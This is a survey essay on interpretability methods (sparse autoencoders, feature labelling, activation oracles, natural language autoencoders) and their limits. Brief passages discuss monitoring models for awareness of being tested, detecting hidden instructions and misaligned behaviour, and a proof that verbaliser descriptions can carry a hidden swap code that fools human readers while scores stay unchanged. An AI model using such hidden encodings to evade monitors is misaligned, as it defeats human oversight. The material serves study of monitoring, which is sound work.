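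The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, because a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower total loss than 2. A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction alone. With $k = 1$, it would return 2 in this example. Another common variant, the JumpReLU, leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

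If feature 2 is also present at strength 1, the activation becomes $(1.5,\ 0.87)$, and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The autoencoder gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 and the other two a strength of 0, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. The correct strengths are 2, 1 and 0, and a search like Olshausen and Field's would come very close to them. Training can change the encoder's weights to reduce such errors, but in this example no single set of weights would get every pair of features right.

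In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the limited power of a sparse autoencoder's encoder is an advantage, because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. The encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model's MLP layers can probably extract the features it finds. This is a reasonable argument for the method, though it doesn't guarantee that the model uses those features.

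### Transcoders, crosscoders and turn averages

An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it was given, so it can describe what is present at one point in a model but not what a layer did. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output:

$$\Big\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - c - \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

Each feature in a transcoder reads from the residual stream before the MLP layer and writes to the stream after it, so researchers can trace a computation from feature to feature without going through the neurons. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the sparse features only have to account for what that path doesn't capture.

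Crosscoders deal with repetition. The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, and separate autoencoders would learn the same feature again at every layer. A crosscoder computes one strength from several layers together and gives the feature a separate writing direction for each:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell e_{i,\ell}^\top h_\ell + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = c_\ell + \sum_i f_i\,d_{i,\ell}.$$

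Turn-averaged autoencoders produce less output than ordinary ones, which list the active features for every token. Those lists can add up to millions of entries for a conversation, many of them about syntax or exact wording. In June 2026, Anthropic described a project that averaged the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an autoencoder on the averages. One test turn contained the wrong answer "95" to a question asking for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

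A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Some loss is expected, because a feature that was strong on one word can have the same average as one that was weak throughout.

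### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Before Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders, they tried to train a language model without superposition, so that its neurons would be readable. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Mixing contexts in one neuron can therefore lower the next-token prediction loss even without superposition.

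"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from an already trained transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features most closely. One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

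A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activity correlated with that of the Arabic feature at 0.91. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found common structure across networks only in whole groups of units. Bricken and colleagues compared features instead of neurons, and could match individual features across networks.

They also ran a control that addresses part of Plate's worry. Text has so much structure that a dictionary might look meaningful whatever the model had learned, so they randomly shuffled the trained model's weights and fitted another autoencoder. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer features of the real model therefore depend on its training as well as on the text.

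One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The missing part may be more important than these percentages suggest, because the team expected there to be many rare features that each contribute very little.

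Sparse autoencoders had worked on a one-layer network, but it was unclear whether they would work on anything larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

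The most famous of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers show, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

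For the steering test, they fixed the feature at ten times the highest value they had observed. If $v$ is the chosen value, this amounts to replacing $h$ with

$$h + \big(v - f_i(h)\big)\,d_i.$$

The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A push that large takes the activations far outside their usual range, and the result mainly shows that pushing along this direction makes the model talk about the bridge.

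Some of the programming features had more specific effects. One was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. Raising its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Lowering it made the model predict the output that the code would have given without the mistake. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers raised it on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. A general push towards talk of arithmetic would not easily produce that answer. However, Templeton and colleagues chose these examples, so they show only what the best features can do.

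They also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

### What researchers use now

Researchers outside the large companies can now download dictionaries instead of training their own. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU autoencoders and skip-transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that others will use them to investigate problems such as made-up facts and flattery. According to Anthropic, its researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important features that were active. They can then use a feature they find, such as one for distress or for awareness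 of being tested, as a probe on other conversations, without having to design the probe from labelled examples.

Dictionary features also have a use in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have known for some years that a language model's activations help predict how a person's brain responds to a sentence, but both the activations and the brain responses are lists of numbers that people can't interpret. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) replaced the activations with dictionary features. They used brain scans of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, and ran the same sentences through Google's Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary was a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first group of features must roughly reconstruct the activations by itself and each later group adds finer detail.

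For each voxel, a small spot in the scan, the researchers selected the features that best predicted its response. About 18 features per voxel, out of 32,000, predicted the response nearly as well as all 2,304 numbers of the residual stream. For voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, adding the features to a simple measure of how unexpected the words were did not improve predictions. The features did improve predictions for voxels that respond more to concrete or to abstract sentences. The researchers selected a feature for descriptions of places for 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, presumably with a negative weight. The features also suggested an interpretation for a group of previously unexplained voxels, which turned out to respond to content about people.

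Two of the features that often helped were measuring sentence length rather than content. They are active on the first token of a text, and Lepori and colleagues had averaged every feature over the sentence, so shorter sentences had higher averages. The averaging itself had created a pattern that looked like a property of the words, which is close to what Plate had warned Elman about. Because Lepori and colleagues had only 18 features per voxel to examine, they could recognise what these two were measuring, and labelled them "token count". The same information would have been much easier to miss in 2,304 unlabelled numbers.

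## Naming features: how labels are made and tested

Training doesn't name features, so researchers name them afterwards. A person can read through 18 features per voxel, as Lepori and colleagues did, but the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. At that scale, researchers leave most of the naming to another language model.

### From activating texts to a label

The basic method is to run the model on a large collection of text, gather the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this for neurons, using GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers scored each description by how accurately GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations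 from it alone. Descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

Automated labelling has since become much cheaper, and researchers now use it mostly on dictionary features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages for each feature, with the active tokens marked. From phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the model labelled one feature as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Its labels scored about as well as human ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

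### Detection, simulation and intervention

A label is only a guess until someone tests it on new texts. In a detection test, a judge (usually a language model) reads the label and a set of texts and decides which of them activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct answers, which is one minus the share of mistakes:

$$\text{detection score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|g_i - y_i|.$$

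Here $N$ is the number of texts, $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is the judge's guess at $y_i$, also 1 or 0.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites an example from the GPT-2 work, a neuron that is active on "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Suppose the neuron's label is "the word 'stop'", and the test has ten active texts and ten random inactive ones. The random texts probably don't contain "stop", so the judge gets all twenty right and the label scores 1. If the inactive texts are instead about bus stops and stop signs, the judge wrongly accepts all ten and the score falls to 0.5, the same as guessing.

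A simulation test, the kind that Bills and colleagues used, asks for the strength of the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true strengths $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\ \sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

On the six tokens "Don't / stop / . / Bus / stop / ahead", the neuron's strengths might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0. A judge who relies on the label predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0. The sum in the numerator is 66.7 and the two sums in the denominator are 83.3 and 133.3, so $r$ is 0.63. On the first three tokens alone, $r$ would be 1.

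Fuzzing lies between detection and simulation. The researcher marks some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores correlated best with people's ratings of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

All these tests concern the texts that activate a feature. An intervention test instead steers the model with the feature and checks whether the output fits the label. Paulo and colleagues measure how much more probability a judge gives the label after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 10 after steered text, the score is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one thing, which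 is trivial to describe.

### How a label can score well and be wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 neuron descriptions generated by GPT-4 with scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active 64% of the time when their descriptions implied they should be, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Philadelphia but not to one about Thursday.

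The original scoring missed such errors because it used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it, and so reveals the mistake, is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

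A poor description might mean that GPT-4 failed to find the right words, or that no short description exists. Smolensky would have expected no short description to exist for single units. OpenAI also considered this possible, since a neuron may be polysemantic or represent something people have no word for.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's top activations are concise and specific but often fail on weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range fixes this but can produce labels too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful method. It shows the labelling model up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the range, then tests the label with a different model. Some of the test passages that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one.

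The choice of texts also affects labeling. When Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of its features were never active, which left nothing to base their labels on. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% were inactive. They also found that average scores hardly depended on the dataset, but individual labels can change while the average stays the same. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions.

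The way researchers assemble a test can inflate the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that ignored the label and only checked whether a text had the number of marks typical of inactive texts was 96.9% accurate, while the language models that read the labels were 83.8% accurate. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a label is right. The labels were still somewhat informative in a simulation test without such cues, where one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it used the real labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

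### What a feature does to the output

A label that correctly describes a feature's inputs may still not describe its effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by giving it prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replacing a "years" neuron's activation with its value for another year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the effects their labels implied.

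Hinton had already described one unit of his family-tree network by what it predicted. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, revived this kind of naming for language models. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. One feature is active in passages about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so an adequate description of it has to include both what activates it and what it promotes.

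In one study, researchers tested how well labels described a feature's effect on a model's output. They steered the model with the feature and with two random features, then asked a judge which set of texts fitted the label. Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test, while labels based on inputs were better at predicting activations, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of label generally worked best on both tests.

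In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder features that seem identical by the usual evidence, since both are active on "green" and promote green-related tokens. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other does not change it. The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changes the model's code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

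The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the rank of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). A random order would average 0.5. With only the top activating texts, Claude averaged 0.457. Adding the promoted tokens lowered the average to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With everything together, it was 0.355. Claude therefore did only slightly better than chance when it had just the texts that researchers normally read, though the sample was small and even the best average was far from 0.

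### Asking questions about an activation

A label describes one feature wherever it occurs. Some researchers now do without the dictionary and train a language model to describe a particular activation in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the original model's activations. The question follows one or more placeholder tokens, and early in the network the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder becomes

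$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is the activation in question. The scaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$. The training questions asked about hidden instructions, about simple properties such as whether a review is positive, and about the words before or after the activation.

The tests of the oracles included models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles had never been trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results are fairly good evidence that they learned something general.

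Oracles are hard to evaluate, however. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The question can also suggest an answer. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction, and one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason for a model's behaviour.

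### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads the description and outputs an estimate $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ of the activation. Training minimises

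$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the estimate is to $h$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

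This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on passages for which Claude Opus 4.5 had guessed what a model might be thinking about, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those guesses. The initial training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions probably don't rely much on a hidden code.

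The descriptions have proved useful for generating hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI agents had to explain a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. Agents given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the model's training data, while dictionary features did not reliably help.

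The method takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens of description for each activation. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that it can work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Many specific claims in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, a judge found support in the text for 64% of claims about the text's theme but only 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

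The Alignment Forum study also trained an autoencoder on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, deliberately starting it from false guesses written by Claude. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason for the high FVE is that the descriptions usually quote the final token correctly. An autoencoder that started with only the paragraph about that token still reached 0.67. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

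Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved that no reconstruction score can rule out this kind of failure. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "dog" and "cat" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If $\pi$ is the swap, then

$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \mathrm{AR}(z),$$

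so every score stays the same, but a person who reads the description is misled. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, put the point philosophically: a sentence can pick out a state without truly describing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have evidence from steering. At the end of a line that rhymes with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and added the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original descriptions to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its next line with the new rhyme. Šekrst and Geld argue, about a similar experiment, that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new instruction. The steering shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that change the model's output, but it doesn't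 show that the original description was true.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader choose between a true account of a conversation and similar false ones. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, where 0% is the score for shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. When given the conversation itself, it scored at least 92%. Readers of the Qwen descriptions were much better at telling which conversation an account belonged to.

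*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives a more favourable result. Qwen3-8B usually predicted when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions thus revealed information that was represented in the model but missing from its direct answers. Longer training improved reconstruction but eventually made the descriptions less useful for dating books. A short final training stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but the reward can cover only claims that a judge can check against the text.

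The hardest test is about the model's own processing: whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that none of their improvements clearly helped with this, and they suggest that the activations may hold little information about the hint's effect. Denamganaï's results point to a different explanation, at least for the two models in that study. A simple linear probe could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

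## Whether dictionary features are the model's own parts

An accurate label for a dictionary feature does not show that the feature is one of the model's own parts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to break activations into features, so it will produce a list of features from any set of activations. Researchers hoped that with a large enough dictionary, this list would match the units the model computes with. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say such a match would require canonical units, which they define as unique (there is only one correct list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none breaks down into smaller units).

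A dictionary can fall short of this and still be useful. Someone looking for clues to a model's odd behaviour only needs some of the entries to be right, although the safety plan that Smith criticised, of listing a model's features and checking for dangerous ones, requires a complete list.

### Larger dictionaries split features, and also merge them

When Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same one-layer model, some features split. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three in a larger dictionary, with one active on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded readable text. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* presented dictionary size as a "knob" for resolution, with larger dictionaries giving a finer view. Splitting is harmless if it only changes the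 resolution.

Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In one experiment they added features from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one, one at a time. If a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature already there, adding it tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. Adding a feature with a similarity above 0.7 to an existing one tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then contained the same information twice.

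The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones had another problem, because some of their features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once. Smith's example of colours and shapes shows why this can happen. A blue square activates two entries if colour and shape have separate ones, but only one if each combination has its own. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the separate entries and $\sqrt2\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ for the combined one. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the combination even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

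Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the writing directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In an earlier version of the work, the parts also included "starts with E".

The decomposition shows that the Einstein direction is close to a sum of other directions, but not that the model assembles Einstein from those parts, and the meta-SAE has the same bias towards sparse answers as other sparse autoencoders. Still, researchers originally hoped that a larger dictionary would get closer to the true list of features. If enlarging a dictionary makes it more complete but less atomic, there may be no size at which it is both. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several sizes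 and keep whichever suits the task.

### Features that are silent where they should be active

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a property with undisputed answers, a word's first letter. Gemma 2 2B can name the letter, and a linear probe can read it from the residual stream. In one of the public dictionaries for the model, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was a fairly good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the feature did not activate on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly.

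A feature for the word "short" itself was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for the "starts with S" feature, but it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Ablating it hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of it that pointed along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They say that the feature for "short" had absorbed the feature for the letter.

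They also proved that the sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one feature implies another. Let $s$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $w$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Any activation that contains $w$ also contains $s$. Now give an autoencoder two entries, with reading directions $e_1, e_2$ and writing directions $d_1, d_2$:

$$e_1 = s - \delta w, \quad e_2 = w, \qquad d_1 = s, \quad d_2 = w + \delta s.$$

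The number $\delta$ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. On any other word that starts with S, the activation is $s$, the entries have strengths 1 and 0, and the decoder returns $s$. On "short", the activation is $s + w$ and the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w.$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever $\delta$ is. But if "short" occurs with probability $p$ and other S-words with probability $q$, the average total strength is

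$$q + (2-\delta)\,p,$$

which is lowest at full absorption. A penalty that also counts the length of the writing directions reduces the saving without removing it. The cost of "short" then falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$, instead of to 1.

In a toy experiment with four features, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly as long as they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only with another, the entry for the broader feature stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present. If the narrower feature occurred with the broader one only 95% of the time, the broader feature's entry still activated when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

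Every language-model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested had some absorption, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and a few they trained for Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more. Their measure only counts cases in which the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to another position.

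Absorption is a particular worry for safety monitoring. A feature for deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features, and someone who read only the texts that activate it would not see the missed cases. Changing the training objective may help. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders, the kind that Lepori and colleagues later used on brain scans. The first group of entries in these autoencoders has to work without the later ones, so it would work less well if a broad feature in it left some cases to a narrower feature in a later group.

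### Nested concepts in the older theory

First letters are probably not a special case, because concepts are nested almost everywhere. Every canary is a bird, for example, and every bird is an animal. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Its hidden units first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish, and then one species from another. Rogers and McClelland called this progressive differentiation and compared it to the way children acquire concepts.

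In 2019, Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained mathematically why networks without a nonlinearity learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Such a network learns each distinction in a time roughly inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Suppose the data describe a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Each item therefore has three properties, sharing two with its nearest relative and one with each of the others. The squared strength of the distinction between animals and plants is $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$, while for canary against salmon it is $3 - 2 = 1$. The strengths are about 1.73 and 1, so the network learns the broad distinction in roughly 60% of the time it needs for the fine one. The broad distinction is stronger because it involves more properties and more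 items.

After training, the network's pattern for a canary is a sum of what all four items share, what sets animals apart from plants, and what sets canaries apart from salmon. If a language model stores nested concepts in a similar way, the word "canary" activates a feature at each level, and a sparse dictionary incurs a penalty for each active feature. A single entry for canaries that includes the broader directions incurs a smaller penalty. This connection is an inference, since Chanin and colleagues do not discuss the connectionist work, and their proof requires only that the concepts be nested, regardless of the order in which they are learned.

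The splitting of features in larger dictionaries looks a little like progressive differentiation, except that it can hide what the separated concepts have in common. A network that learns to tell canaries from salmon keeps the pattern they share. Hinton and his co-authors relied on such a pattern to generalize a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas. An autoencoder with a new entry for canaries may stop activating "animal" for them. The shared pattern would still be in the model's activations, but a reader of the dictionary would no longer see it.

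### Different seeds and random baselines

If dictionary features are parts of the model, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should contain them too. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries in each dictionary, only about 30% of the features were shared. Dictionaries trained as top-k autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

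Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script recurred even in a different model, but one conspicuous feature can recur when most of the dictionary does not. A defender of dictionaries could also reply that the model has far more features than either dictionary has entries, and that each training run finds a different selection of real ones. This may be right, and many individual features would then be real, but no single dictionary would be the model's list of parts. Good performance does not settle the question either, since a dictionary can do well on functional tests without having reproducible features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

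In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on versions of the Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about the same on automated labeling and reconstruction as features from the trained models. Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model had likewise produced many single-token features. These are easy to label and require no learning, because each token enters the network with its own vector. A high average score can therefore reflect the text more than the model. But Bricken and colleagues' comparison suggests that a trained model's features also reflect what it has learned.

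Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They restricted either the features' directions or their activation patterns to random values, and compared these partly random dictionaries with fully trained ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
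| Detecting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is stronger evidence against the tests than against the features. If a partly random dictionary can pass, passing is weak evidence that a trained one has found the model's parts, and much of the evidence that made sparse autoencoders popular is weak for the same reason. More specific interventions, such as Templeton and colleagues' test of the addition feature, are harder to dismiss, because a random direction is unlikely to make a model mistake multiplication for addition.

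### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whatever a dictionary contains, its features do not add up to the whole activation. Researchers often measure how much is missing by running the model on the reconstruction and reporting the share of the prediction loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the share recovered is $7.8/8$, or 97.5%. That share is high, but if it takes ten times as much computing power to train a model to a loss of 2.0 as to 2.2, the model with the reconstruction performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

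Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through a model takes several. He also pointed out that a dictionary with only 10% of a model's features might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion to computing power is hard to get right because it depends on finding a suitable scaling curve.

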